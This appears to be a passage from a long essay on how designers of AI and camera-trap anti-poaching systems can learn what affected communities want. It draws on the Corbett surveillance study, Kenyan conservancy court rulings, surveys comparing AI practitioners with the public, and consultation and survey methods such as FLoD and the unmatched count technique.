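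### The women of Corbett

Trishant Simlai, a Cambridge researcher who had trained as a wildlife biologist, did research around the reserve from October 2018 to December 2019. He interviewed 270 people, many of them women from nearby villages. Simlai, Chris Sandbrook and their colleagues published the results in November 2024 as *The Gendered Forest*. Sandbrook is a social scientist who directs Cambridge's master's course in conservation leadership.

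The women go into the forest every day for firewood, grass and herbs, which they have a legal right to collect in some areas at its edge. Many also spend long hours there to escape alcoholism and domestic violence at home, which the University of Cambridge says are widespread in the district. Simlai told Mongabay India that with no men present, the women can smoke, drink, and talk about sex and their fathers-in-law.

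The forest department had set up camera traps to count tigers and deter illegal activity. Male rangers installed them in the core of the reserve and in the outer areas that the women use. Rangers also flew drones over the women to frighten them out of the forest and stop them collecting what the law allowed them to take.

In 2017 a camera trap photographed a woman relieving herself. Male forest staff circulated the picture, according to Mongabay's *Camera traps, drones meant for wildlife can spy on women* (2024), and it spread through local Facebook and WhatsApp groups. The woman belonged to a marginalised caste, and a local activist told Simlai that the staff would never have done this to a woman of higher standing. ETV Bharat's *'We Feel Free In Forest But...'* (2024) reports that villagers then smashed and burned every camera trap they could find.

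The cameras changed how women behaved even when nobody misused the pictures. Some took unfamiliar paths to avoid the cameras. One said she felt like a thief in front of a camera, even when picking up dead wood. Others stopped sitting with their tunics above their knees. Many sang and talked more quietly because they did not know who was listening.

The quiet is dangerous because a silent group is more likely to surprise an animal. Women sing loudly on their way into the forest so that tigers and elephants will hear them and move off. A tiger later killed one of the women Simlai had interviewed. Her death illustrates the risk, but nothing in the published accounts shows that she was keeping quiet because of a camera.

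One woman ran to the nearest camera when her husband was drunk and violent, so that it would record him. Simlai stresses that this was a single incident.

A designer who looked only for coercion would miss some of these harms, because nobody orders women to stop singing near a camera. The drones did coerce women, but a designer who checked only whom the law bars from the forest would have missed these women, because the law allows them in.

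### What officials and village leaders would have missed

If the designers of a camera system for Corbett had consulted the forest department and the male heads of a few villages, the department would probably have answered as its chief wildlife official, R.K. Mishra, did when the study appeared. He told ETV Bharat that the cameras served to monitor tigers and prevent illegal activity, that the department respected villagers' privacy, and that the report did not suggest any misuse. Some of his staff had a low opinion of the women, and an upper-caste guard told Simlai that those from one village went into the forest mainly for improper purposes.

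Village leaders would probably have mentioned the photograph, since it led people to burn the cameras. They are much less likely to have explained that women go to the forest to avoid their husbands. The women value the forest partly because men don't know what they do there. According to the University of Cambridge, male villagers also misused the technology to watch women, so some men in the meeting might have had a reason to keep quiet.

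Asking the women might not have been enough either. Simlai told Mongabay India that they had always feared the cameras but had not thought of them as a matter of consent or privacy. They had bigger problems, including tigers, lost land and shrinking rights to use the forest. A woman who complained could expect officials to ask first what she had been doing in the forest. Separate meetings for women would have removed one obstacle, but a designer who heard no objections could still have mistaken the women's fear for acceptance.

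Simlai says that even the most junior forest staff across India can see camera-trap pictures, and that many of these staff are friendly with men in the villages. Designers could set image-recognition software to delete every photograph of a person before anyone looks at it, or to collect those photographs in a folder for the guards. Without knowing why the women had stopped singing, a tiger biologist might see no reason to prefer the first design.

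### How far one site can take the argument

Long fieldwork in one place is good for finding things that nobody thought to ask about. It can show that particular events happened, how one led to another, and what they meant to the people involved. Simlai could connect a camera on a tree to the risk of a tiger attack because he had learned why women sing. A questionnaire about attitudes to cameras would probably not have included a question about singing.

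Ethnographers don't usually draw random samples, so the interviews can't show what share of women around Corbett changed their behaviour or how common such abuse is in other parks. Simlai and his colleagues treat the deliberate intimidation as a worst case. They say wildlife cameras record people unintentionally in many places, including British national parks. Jaime Paneque-Gálvez, a geographer in Mexico who had no part in the study, told Science Media Centre Spain that similar harm is likely in many other regions. Researchers have also told Simlai that the same thing happens at their own sites. These statements are a good reason to look for the problem elsewhere, but we can't use them to estimate how common it is.

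Results from one site also cannot be assumed to apply equally to all its residents. In *Negotiating the Panoptic Gaze*, his doctoral thesis on the same reserve, Simlai argues that the effects of surveillance vary with caste and gender, so two women of different castes may face different risks from the same camera.

The response from conservation bodies was mixed. Mishra announced an investigation that would involve villagers, and said the department would also question the researchers. Simlai says the department then tried to discredit him and alleged that he had broken the terms of his research permit. He replies that the permit covered a separate study of forest staff, and that he needed no permission to interview people in villages outside the reserve. Fauna & Flora International, a conservation charity, asked him to help write guidelines for its projects in several countries. Indian conservation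 organisations mostly stayed silent.

A union of women from the villages invited the researcher to speak and supported his findings. He wants rules on who may see the cameras' pictures, and he wants conservationists to ask villages for permission first, a prospect that a friend had raised with him as a worry. He does not want the cameras banned, and he thinks some headlines exaggerated his work by suggesting that the state had set out to spy on women.

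### Stand-ins for the residents

Few designers can spend 14 months in a village, so they usually rely on somebody to speak for the residents. The most convenient choice is a partner organisation that already works there and describes its projects as community projects.

The Northern Rangelands Trust, a Kenyan conservation group, supports wildlife conservancies on land that herders use. In 2021, 165 residents of Isiolo county challenged two of them, Biliqo Bulesa and Cherab. They argued that the trust and its local partners had mapped the land, recruited rangers and put up buildings without the wider community's consent. They also accused armed rangers of violence, which the trust denied. The trust replied that residents had set up the conservancies voluntarily through registered local organisations, that it gave only technical support, and that the petitioners had declined to take part.

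The Environment and Land Court ruled for the residents in January 2025 in *Osman & 164 others v Northern Rangelands Trust & 8 others* (2025). The judges noted that the trust's documents all dated from after the case began. They saw no records of official public meetings about the conservancies before then, and no study of how a conservancy would affect herders. They ordered both conservancies to close and barred 53 rangers from operating in the area, according to Mongabay's *Kenyan court orders two community wildlife conservancies shut down* (2025).

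The trust later asked the court to reopen the case so that two local groups, one of them the Cherab conservancy itself, could present the residents' views. Both sides therefore claimed to speak for the community. Mwananchi's *Blow to Northern Rangelands quest for Isiolo conservancies* reports that the court refused to let the conservancies keep operating during an appeal. The judgment established that nobody had consulted residents properly, but not what most of them wanted. Even the lead petitioner, Abdirahman Osman, said he did not oppose the concept of conservation.

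A body can also lawfully represent a community and still leave out some of the people who depend on the land. Kamuthe, a conservancy of 76,602 acres in Garissa county, describes itself as community-driven. Two residents told a Kenyan court that its founders had imposed it without consultation and that it denied herders access to grazing. In September 2025 the judge accepted Kamuthe's registration as a community but ruled that it had unlawfully turned part of its land into a conservancy, according to allAfrica's *High Court Revokes Title of 76,000-Acre Kamuthe Wildlife Conservancy* (2025). Muthoni (2025), in *Court cancels wildlife conservancy licence, finds 76000 acres illegally allocated*, puts part of the blame on the state wildlife service. A designer who had checked only that the community was registered would have missed the residents' objections.

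Herders and migrants are easy to leave out because membership lists tend to include people who are settled and recognised. A herder may be two districts away when a meeting is held, and a recent migrant may have no standing with the elders who call it. A consultation organised by ethnic group can also miss people who hide their identity, as some Waata did in the 1962 census.

Another failure is elite capture, in which the better-placed members of a community take control of a project's decisions or benefits. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, warns that outside organisations can make this worse by relying on traditional leaders or on local charities that answer to one person. It reports that officials, entrepreneurs and local elites have captured income from wildlife tourism in East Africa. Outsiders often cannot see this happening because the people who would tell them are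 not included in the discussions.

Benefits can miss most residents even without theft. *Institutional Rhetoric Versus Local Reality* (Kicheleri, Treue and colleagues, 2018) used focus groups, interviews and a questionnaire to study Burunge, a wildlife management area in Tanzania. Local people had played only a limited part in setting it up and running it. Some benefits had reached the villages collectively, but residents saw no gain to their own livelihoods. A village leader who reported that the project was bringing benefits and most households, who would have disagreed, could all have been honest.

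Designers of anti-poaching AI most often treat the wildlife agency as the client because it owns the patrol records, employs the users and can sign an agreement. PAWS and WildFlow both depend on such agencies. In Corbett, the client would have been the department whose staff flew the drones. An agency can properly speak for the law and for its rangers, whose lives are at risk, but it is badly placed to speak for the people it arrests.

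Emogor's work with hunters in Nigeria suggests that a designer who comes from the area avoids some of these mistakes. But knowing the neighbours from growing up beside a park does not give a designer the authority to accept a project for them.

### If the community has no single view

A sceptic may argue that if hunters, farmers, herders, wives and husbands want different things, there is no community view for designers to respect. On this view, designers may as well follow the law or their own judgement.

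The objection is right that "the community wants this" is usually a claim about some of its members. U4 criticises projects that treat a community as a single place or a set of shared norms and so overlook the competing interests inside it. A designer who cannot say which residents support a system and which oppose it does not yet know much about local opinion.

Disagreement among residents does not entitle the designers to follow their own preferences. The people who build and fund conservation software also disagree with each other, as do members of parliament, yet countries still have wildlife policies. Divided groups often decide by a vote or another procedure that the losers can accept. Abizadeh rejects the idea that a people must have one will before politics begins. He argues that power becomes legitimate when those who hold it and those under it justify it to each other as free equals,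 and he denies that a permanent majority may simply impose its wishes on a minority. By that standard, disagreement among residents makes consultation more necessary.

Some claims don't depend on what the community as a whole thinks. The woman in the photograph had a complaint whether or not her village approved of camera traps, and a vote of the village men could not have cancelled it. Other questions may have an answer that most people can accept once somebody asks them separately. Residents who are bitterly divided over hunting might all agree that guards should not keep pictures of women.

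Cases are hard when community members disagree and one decision has to apply to all of them. A farmer who has lost cattle to thieves may want a drone to patrol a grazing area, while the herder next door does not. Designers cannot satisfy both, but they can find out who would bear the burden and record the objection under the herder's name instead of reporting that the community agreed.

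## Disagreement over ends, priorities, facts and trust

A designer who has recorded that the herder objects to the drone still doesn't know why. The herder may want the grazing land left alone whatever the thieves do, doubt that a drone would ever find a thief, or expect the police to use it against him. Meeting one of these objections would not resolve the other two.

A divergence is a difference in what the designers and the affected community want or believe about a project, whether over ends, priorities, facts or trust. Bondi and colleagues list a complete lack of interest separately, which makes sense because someone who doesn't care about a project has no competing aim for it.

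| Divergence | What people differ about | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Whether the aim is worth pursuing | If everyone agreed on the facts, would the objector still reject the aim? |
| Priorities | How the aim ranks against others | Do both sides accept the aim but rank it differently? |
| Facts | What the system would do | Do the two sides predict different effects? |
| Trust | What the deployer would do with the system | Would the objector accept the same tool from another deployer? |
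| Lack of interest | Whether the project deserves any attention | Would the person still not care if it worked and came from someone they trusted? |

Agreeing on the facts would not settle a dispute over ends or priorities. To tell the two apart, the designers have to find out whether the objector accepts the project's aim. Someone who wants fewer snares and fewer crop raids, but would leave several snares in place to prevent one raid, disagrees with the PAWS designers only about priorities.

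### Five residents refuse the same cameras

Suppose a wildlife authority wants to put cameras on twenty forest paths, with software that recognises people in the pictures and alerts the nearest rangers. Five residents object to the plan.

A hunter who sees nothing wrong with killing antelope for meat would disagree with the designers about ends even if everyone agreed on how many antelope were left. A more accurate camera would only make the project worse for him. The designers could look for a narrower aim that he shares, such as catching ivory gangs from elsewhere. If he rejects that too, they have to decide whose values the project should serve, whatever changes they make to the software.

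A farmer would be glad to see fewer poachers, but elephants have eaten her maize twice this year and she wants the authority to deal with that first. Telling her that poaching is serious would not help, since she already agrees. The designers could put half of the cameras at the edge of the fields, or the authority could build her a fence before it buys any cameras.

A young man who once carried meat for hunters predicts that the hunters will notice the cameras within a week and take other paths. This is a dispute about facts, so the designers could settle it with a trial, putting cameras on a few paths for a month and looking for fresh tracks on the others. He knows the forest better than the designers do and may well be right, in which case they would have to change the design.

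A woman who collects firewood would accept the cameras if a committee of village women received the pictures, but she doesn't want rangers looking at her. Better image recognition would not reassure her, because it would also help the rangers find her. The authority could give the committee control of the pictures, or it could stop arresting firewood collectors and keep to that long enough for her to trust it.

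The shopkeeper never goes into the forest and doesn't want to spend an afternoon discussing it. The designers can leave him alone, as long as they don't count him as a supporter. But if most residents feel as he does, a system that relies on them to report broken cameras will not last, and the designers should ask what people would rather have.

A show of hands would have recorded five votes against the cameras and none of the reasons.

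### Mixed and hidden reasons

People often disagree for several of these reasons at once. For *Ranger perceptions of the role of local communities in providing actionable information*, Anagnostou, Mwedde and colleagues interviewed 30 staff of the Uganda Wildlife Authority and other organisations, many of them about Murchison Falls. The staff thought that residents who were angry about wildlife damage were reluctant to report poachers. Those residents assumed that there were too many animals, which is a belief about facts. They also felt that the authority ignored their complaints, which gave them a reason to distrust it, and a wildlife count would not remove that reason even if it changed their minds about the number of animals.

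People also hide their reasons. A hunter who tells a ranger that he sees nothing wrong with hunting risks becoming a suspect, so he may say he is worried about privacy instead. The designers can test this by offering to blur every face. If he immediately raises another objection, privacy was probably not his main reason.

The firewood collector's distrust is partly a prediction that rangers will misuse her picture. It should still be separated from other disputes about facts, because the relevant evidence is how the rangers have behaved, and no test of the camera could settle it. The women in Corbett had good grounds for distrust because forest staff had circulated a woman's photograph.

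Residents at Murchison Falls already choose which of two kinds of ranger from the same authority to talk to. Outreach rangers, who usually wear casual clothes and help with wildlife damage, told Anagnostou and colleagues that they hear far more about poaching than the armed law-enforcement rangers do. In a questionnaire answered by fewer than thirty staff, 87% strongly agreed that people must trust a ranger before they will report anything. The researchers did not ask residents.

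### Values, interests and hardship

A person's values are what she thinks is good or right, for other people as well as for herself. Her interests are what makes her own life go better or worse. A bushmeat seller might believe that the park should exist and still oppose the cameras because they threaten his living. If he would accept the cameras once he was fully compensated for his loss, he is defending his interests, and the authority could offer him money or another livelihood. A hunter who makes an offering to a god before each trip might refuse any sum, which would suggest that his objection rests on his values.

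Designers have interests too. A computer scientist will probably get a publication out of a camera trial and none out of a fence.

Bondi and colleagues point out that people's preferences depend on their circumstances and might change if those circumstances improved. The firewood collector might agree to cameras on every path in exchange for permission to gather dead wood because she has no other fuel, but refuse if she had a gas stove. Her agreement would show that she could put up with the cameras, but not whether she thought them acceptable. Philosophers call preferences "adaptive" when people have fitted them to narrow options, and they disagree about when anyone else may discount them.

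### Moral disagreement without relativism

Designers can call their dispute with the hunter a moral disagreement without admitting that his view is as good as theirs, though they may hesitate because the term seems to imply this. Two doctors who diagnose the same patient differently disagree, even though at least one of them is wrong. Similarly, if killing elephants is wrong, a community that finds it acceptable is mistaken but still disagrees with the designers.

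Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or some other standpoint. In its simplest form, it makes the disagreement harder to explain, because killing elephants could be acceptable by the hunters' standards and wrong by the designers', and both claims would be true without contradicting each other. A relativist can reply that the sides still want incompatible things, since one wants to kill the elephant and the other wants it to live. The conflict is real on either account, so designers can recognise it without first deciding whether morality is relative.

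Relativism would not require the designers to defer to the hunters either. If the designers' own culture approved of stopping the hunt, stopping it would be right by that culture's standards. The theory also has awkward implications within a community. If the majority set a village's standards, and those standards allowed guards to photograph women in the forest, a woman who called this wrong would be mistaken by definition.

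Persistent disagreement gives a more serious reason to doubt that either side is right. When informed and careful people keep disagreeing about a moral question, the best explanation may be that there is no moral fact for them to discover. This argument applies only when everyone agrees about the empirical facts and nobody has much to gain or lose, and disputes about poaching rarely meet those conditions.

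### How AI practitioners rank values

The five residents are invented, but several surveys have compared people who build AI with the public. For *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 743 Americans, 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and 175 AI practitioners, most of them recruited through Twitter. Removing people who failed attention checks left 516, 607 and 140. Participants picked the five most important of twelve values for AI systems, then rated some of the values in settings such as a clinic or a bank, and chose between pairs of conflicting values.

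In the census-matched group, 76% chose safety as one of their five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also rated the values as less important on average. Since participants generally rated the values as very or extremely important, the two groups differ mostly over priorities.

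The groups were closer when they had to choose between two values. All of them put safety ahead of autonomy, and privacy ahead of performance. The census-matched group divided almost evenly between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned further towards fairness, though this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for people's backgrounds and the setting. Among practitioners, 52% called themselves liberal, against 26% of the census-matched group, and this political difference accounts for about 27% of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness.

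*From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of AI practitioners, points out that the survey gives little information about why people rank the values as they do. A practitioner might put safety lower because she cares less about it, which would be a difference in priorities, or because she thinks AI systems are already fairly safe, which would be a difference over facts.

### Predictions and weights

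A German survey comes closer to separating the two. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, such as AI deciding legal cases. Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts generally expected more benefit and less risk. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports that benefits influenced the experts' overall judgements about three times as strongly as risks did, while risks counted for considerably more with the public.

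People who agree about what a project will do can still disagree about whether to support it, simply because they weigh benefits and risks differently. Suppose two people agree that a camera system has a benefit of 4 and a risk of 6 on the same scale. One counts benefits three times as heavily as risks, gets 3 × 4 − 6 = 6, and supports the system. The other weighs them equally, gets 4 − 6 = −2, and opposes it.

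People's answers do not separate neatly into predictions and values. In both German groups, people who saw a large benefit in something tended to see less risk in it, so a prediction may partly reflect how much someone likes the idea. A rating of "risk" can also combine how likely someone thinks an outcome is with how bad they think it would be.

The German data date from early 2023, but later American surveys also found a wide gap. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. eWeek reports that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public, while 15% of the experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) collects more recent Pew figures that are little different, with 9% of the public more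 excited and 52% more concerned. Another 37% chose a middle answer, and Roser warns that the answers offered affect the result.

The most recent comparison, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), analysed 2025 survey answers from 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public. Most people in both groups opposed letting companies train AI on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent, but 31% of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find it burdensome to ask permission, and that faster development may bring them better pay or promotion. If so, differing interests explain part of what looks like a disagreement over values. The percentages are rough, because the sample was small and people volunteered through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site.

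### What conservationists agree on

Conservationists often help design anti-poaching projects too. Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided*, asked 9,264 conservationists from 149 countries how far they agreed with 38 statements. Only 5.4% opposed "people-centred conservation", a group of statements that includes giving a voice to people affected by conservation and not harming poor people. Only 2.3% opposed "science-led ecocentrism", which includes conserving nature for its own sake and relying on strict protected areas.

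Most conservationists therefore supported both, but they were not asked to choose between them. Someone could agree that villagers must have a voice and that parks need strict protection without saying which should take priority if the villagers voted against the cameras. Sandbrook and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that even moderate differences of opinion may lead to very different priorities when there are trade-offs. Respondents disagreed most about whether it is acceptable to displace people to make space for protected areas.

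Conservationists from Africa, Asia, and South and Central America also tended to be more people-centred than those from Europe, North America and Oceania. The researchers did not survey residents, so their results do not measure the gap between conservationists and the people living beside a park. Their online questionnaire also reached too many highly educated people from wealthy and English-speaking countries to represent the whole profession. Still, the results show that what conservationists want may depend on which conservationists are running the project.

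### One village is not an average

None of these surveys set out to sample people who live beside a park. Jakesch and colleagues asked Americans about medical records, loans, advertisements and films, and none of their questions involved an armed ranger responding to the system's output. The researchers hypothesize that people outside the West would disagree with practitioners even more sharply.

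An average also does not show how opinion is distributed. If 50% of the residents of ten equally large villages support cameras, every village may be evenly split, or five villages may be unanimously in favour and the other five unanimously against. In the second case, the authority could put cameras only in the five villages that support them.

A project's own team may be just as untypical of its profession. Emogor, who helped develop WildFlow, was concerned about hunters' lost income, which nobody could have guessed from the average opinion of AI practitioners.

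The surveys give designers a reason to doubt that other people share their ranking of values. Jakesch and colleagues describe a "false consensus effect", in which like-minded people assume that the wider population agrees with them. A team can correct for this only by asking the people in the village how they rank those values.

### Would a better explanation end the dispute?

Designers might hope that most of these conflicts are misunderstandings, and that residents would accept the cameras if somebody explained them properly. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), based on a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, concludes that they tend to share this "deficit model" of the public, in which people object to a technology because they know too little about it. The researchers also prefer to involve the public late in development rather than early, when the main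 choices are still open.

Misunderstanding can contribute to distrust. An honest account of what the cameras in Corbett recorded might have reassured the women who lowered their voices near them. Brauner and colleagues also review some research that links familiarity with AI to greater trust in it.

Other studies in the same review point the opposite way. One found that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. Another compared 375 laypeople with 46 experts on nanotechnology and found that their differences reflected values as well as knowledge. Jakesch and colleagues found that familiarity with machine learning did not predict different value priorities, although one might expect it to if ignorance caused the disagreement. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it cannot show how an explanation would change anyone's mind, and none of it comes from a dispute over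 poaching.

An explanation could affect the five residents differently. It might persuade the young man, if the designers had evidence that hunters rarely notice the cameras. The farmer and the old hunter could understand the system and still say no. The firewood collector might object more strongly. A critic whom Bondi and colleagues cite warns that pictures from TrailGuard could identify individuals, and learning this would give her a new reason to refuse if she had thought that the cameras only counted animals.

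Explaining the system is still worthwhile, because residents are entitled to know what it does and some objections will disappear. If the designers then ask again, the remaining objections probably don't come from residents misunderstanding the system, and may come from something the designers themselves misunderstand. The young man, for example, could explain to them how hunters choose a path.

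## Methods for finding out what a community wants

A resident who knows how hunters choose a path will explain it only if somebody asks him and he can answer without getting anyone arrested. Around a national park, he may not be asked, because people who organise consultations usually arrive with a list of proposals. He may also be unable to answer safely, because hunting is a crime and an honest answer may mean admitting to it.

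Researchers hold workshops in which residents go through a project's reasoning and dispute it step by step. They also use surveys. Some estimate how many households hunt without revealing which ones, and in others people choose between packages of measures. These methods can give different results for the same village, since one person may hunt, want hunting to stay illegal and care most about a fence.

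### How First Line of Defence works

First Line of Defence (FLoD) is a procedure for comparing what the designers of an anti-poaching project assume with what residents believe. IIED launched it in 2016 with the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups. FLoD is meant for projects that try to involve communities in tackling the illegal wildlife trade, according to IIED's *First Line of Defence (FLoD)*.

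The comparison relies on a theory of change, which sets out the steps by which a project is supposed to reach its goal and the assumptions behind them. For the cameras on forest paths, the steps might be that a camera photographs a hunter, the software alerts rangers, they arrive in time to arrest him, other hunters hear about the arrest and stay at home, and the antelope recover. A resident could dispute any of these steps.

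In *Local communities*, Skinner, Dublin and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps. It starts from a general theory of change with four ways to reduce illegal trade: strengthening the deterrents against taking part, increasing what people gain from looking after wildlife, reducing the burdens of living beside it, and giving people other ways to earn money.

An independent team runs the process so that residents can speak freely. The team needs at least two people, one to lead discussions and one to record them, and an interpreter who belongs to neither side. After visiting the site, the team holds a two-day opening workshop with designers and community representatives. The participants agree on how to divide the community into focus groups, which must at least separate people by gender and age.

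Next, the team interviews the designers, who score a list of coded assumptions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For instance, A-I7 is "Existing formal sanctions are fair", and A-I3 is that law-enforcement officers play no part in the illegal trade. B-I10 is that local elites do not capture the benefits from wildlife, and C-R2 is that people become less hostile to wildlife when it costs them less. The team redraws the general theory of change to fit the designers' answers, and the designers check it.

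In this interview, the designers commit to their reasons before they hear any objections, so an authority that gave A-I3 a 5 could not easily claim later that it had always taken corrupt rangers into account.

The team then takes the designers' assumptions to the focus groups. Each group has up to 15 people and meets for about six hours. Its members must agree on one score for each statement, and they can bargain over it with wooden or beaded animals, using elephants for a positive answer and lions for a negative one. The team projects the scores so that participants can correct them. At the end, the group divides about 30 beads among the four routes to show where efforts against the illegal trade should go. Thirty does not divide evenly by four, so the group cannot give every route the same weight.

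Up to 30 people from the focus groups then attend a whole-community meeting, where they discuss why the groups gave different answers. Scores of 5, 4 and 5 for a statement count as general agreement, but scores of 5, 1 and 5 do not. If the young women gave the 1, an average of 3.7 would hide their objection.

The team uses the scores and notes to write the community's theory of change. Designers and residents compare it with the designers' version at a two-day feedback workshop and recommend changes. The team then publishes the lessons, and the designers and residents adjust the project and monitor the results.

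With four focus groups, the recommended times add up to at least 22 working days, not counting travel, compared with 14 months for the fieldwork around Corbett. But residents spend most of the shorter process responding to statements that somebody else wrote. None of the standard assumptions mentions cameras, drones or who sees the pictures. An AI team would have to add its own assumptions, such as that hunters will not notice the cameras or that women do not mind rangers seeing photographs of them.

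### What the Kenyan pilots found

IUCN, IIED and local partners tried FLoD at three sites in southern Kenya, all in Maasai herding country. Olderkesi is a 7,000-acre conservancy beside the Maasai Mara reserve, and Kilitome is a 6,000-acre conservancy beside Amboseli National Park. The third site, Shompole and Olkiramatian in the southern Rift Valley, has about 111,000 acres under conservation and some 16,000 residents.

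Dublin, Roe and Skinner report in *Local Communities* that residents generally saw strong laws and heavy penalties as fair. Residents also thought law enforcement was important as long as the authorities worked in partnership with them, and believed that social pressure helped to stop poaching. A designer who made assumption A-I7 would have been largely right.

But residents objected strongly that the government responded faster and more forcefully to poaching and retaliatory killings than to the deaths, injuries and losses that wildlife caused. A herder may think prison a fair penalty for ivory poaching and still resent that rangers come sooner when an elephant is killed than when a neighbour is. Software that alerts rangers to poachers within seconds would widen that gap unless somebody also sped up the response to injured people and trampled fields.

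The pilots found other differences that designers could easily have missed. Residents cared more about keeping the whole ecosystem healthy than about poaching. Views differed between very similar communities and, within the same community, between men and women and between older and younger people.

People who developed the method reported these findings as general lessons, without scores. All three sites also had a conservation or tourism partner, and the pilots concerned valuable products such as ivory. Residents who accept heavy penalties for ivory poaching might feel differently about a neighbour who snared an antelope.

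Two of the partners told a meeting in Nairobi that FLoD had changed their work. IUCN's *Initiative ready for scale up* (2019) quotes the owner of Cottar's Safari Service, the partner at Olderkesi, who had changed the company's programme to include young people and women. The landowners' association at Shompole and Olkiramatian used residents' views in its five-year strategy. Neither account shows whether poaching fell or residents were happier with the result.

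### When not to start

Skinner and colleagues list conditions that a site has to meet. Their instruction is "Do not use FLoD methodology" if the designers are unwilling to adapt their project to what they learn, if no long-term partner will carry out recommendations that contradict the partner's own theory, or if the process could start a conflict that nobody could manage. These rules keep residents from giving up several days to a consultation that cannot change anything.

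However, the rule stops only the consultation, so designers who refuse to adapt can skip FLoD and put up the cameras anyway. A funder could prevent this by refusing to pay for any project whose designers would fail the test.

The conditions also rule out FLoD where community members are unwilling to take part. This is reasonable, since nobody should force people into a workshop, but a village that wants nothing to do with the designers will then be missing from the results, and somebody has to record its position in another way.

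Residents who do take part can reject an assumption and even revise the project's intended impact. The bead exercise is less open, because residents can show where to place efforts to reduce the illegal trade but have no pile for making no effort. The project also usually exists by the time residents are consulted. FLoD's developers had not used FLoD to design a new project by 2018, and IUCN and IIED's *Local Communities* (2021) still reported tests only on existing projects.

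### Counting hunters without identifying them

People have reason not to admit to hunting in a focus group, where up to fourteen neighbours are listening. The unmatched count technique lets them report a sensitive activity without admitting to it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group sees a list of harmless activities, such as growing maize, keeping goats, visiting a clinic and travelling to the capital, and each person says how many apply to their household, but not which ones. The treatment group sees the same list with one more item, such as hunting in the park to sell the meat. An answer of "three" does not reveal whether hunting is one of the three.

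The estimate is a subtraction:

p = T − C

- p is the estimated share of households that hunt.
- T is the mean number of items that the treatment group reports.
- C is the mean number that the control group reports.

Each household gets one of the two lists at random, so the harmless items should add about the same amount to both means. In the treatment group, only households that hunt add one to their answers. The difference between the means is therefore the share of households that hunt. In an invented survey where the treatment group reports 2.52 items on average and the control group 2.10, the estimate is 2.52 − 2.10 = 0.42, or 42%.

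This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If each group has 1,000 households and the answers have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error is roughly 9 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 51%. A direct question would have a margin of about 2 points if all 2,000 households answered it honestly. But many hunters would not, so the direct question would give a precise estimate that is too low.

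The technique can still expose a hunter who has done all four harmless things as well, because he would have to answer "five". Researchers therefore choose items that rarely all apply to the same household. Someone who distrusts the interviewer may also give too low a number.

Travers and colleagues used the technique around Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls, and estimated that 42% of households had hunted commercially. They surveyed 1,955 households within three kilometres of a park boundary, and the estimate covers a single year (Roe 2016, *Pro-poor responses to wildlife crime*). They also estimated that 35% had hunted for food, but some households did both, so adding the two figures would count those households twice.

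Household surveys do not depend on where rangers walk, so they are a useful check on patrol records like those PAWS was trained on at Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth. At Murchison Falls, a household survey and the wildlife authority's records showed commercial hunting in similar places. They matched less well at Queen Elizabeth, probably because there are more ways to enter that park illegally.

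The survey conceals which households hunt, but it can show which areas have the most hunters. *Taking action against wildlife crime in Uganda* (2017), a policy brief from U-PCLG, a Ugandan network on poverty and conservation, reports that the wildlife authority was a partner in the research and that the park plans that followed identify hotspots and target groups. The authority could hire scouts in a hotspot or send more patrols there, and residents who answer in confidence have no control over which it does.

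Households may hunt without approving of it, so an estimate of 42% does not mean that 42% of households approve of hunting. In separate interviews, most hunters said they hunted for money, and the largest group did so only when they had something to pay for, such as school fees or medical bills. A successful trip could bring in 100,000 Ugandan shillings, about five days' wages. One man told the researchers, "I cannot stop hunting without another way of earning money". Designers can learn from his hunting how few options he has, but they would have to ask him separately whether he thinks it is right.

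### How a choice experiment works

In a choice experiment, each respondent sees two packages of measures and picks one. One package might combine village scouts with more effective patrols, and the other might combine support for small businesses with a legal hunting trade. From many choices between different combinations, researchers can estimate how much each measure adds to a package's appeal.

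The usual model treats the value of a package as the sum of its parts:

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

- V is the value of the package to a typical respondent.
- x₁ is the amount of the first measure, such as 1 with scouts and 0 without them.
- β₁ is the coefficient of that measure, which is the value that one unit of it adds.

The probability that someone chooses package A over package B is 1 / (1 + e^−(Vₐ − V_b)), where e is about 2.718. If the packages are equally good, the probability is 50%. A measure makes people more likely to choose a package if its coefficient is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, if scouts have a coefficient of 0.64, people will choose a package with scouts over an otherwise identical package without them about 65% of the time.

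### What residents chose around the Ugandan parks

Travers and colleagues ran a choice experiment around the two parks. One measure was to set aside 25% or 50% of the shared tourism revenue to reduce damage by wildlife. Another was to have village scouts respond to such damage and act as a link with the authority. Other options were support for wildlife-friendly businesses, patrols that were more likely to detect crime, and a regulated trade in certain hunted species if the hunting was sustainable.

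The table shows each park's coefficients from Travers and Milner-Gulland (2019), *Using experimental methods to measure involvement in illegal wildlife trade*. Under the model, each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Measure | Murchison Falls | Queen Elizabeth |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing wildlife damage | 0.05 (−0.23 to 0.34) | 1.00 (0.60 to 1.45) |
| Village scouts | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.59) | 0.64 (0.37 to 0.97) |
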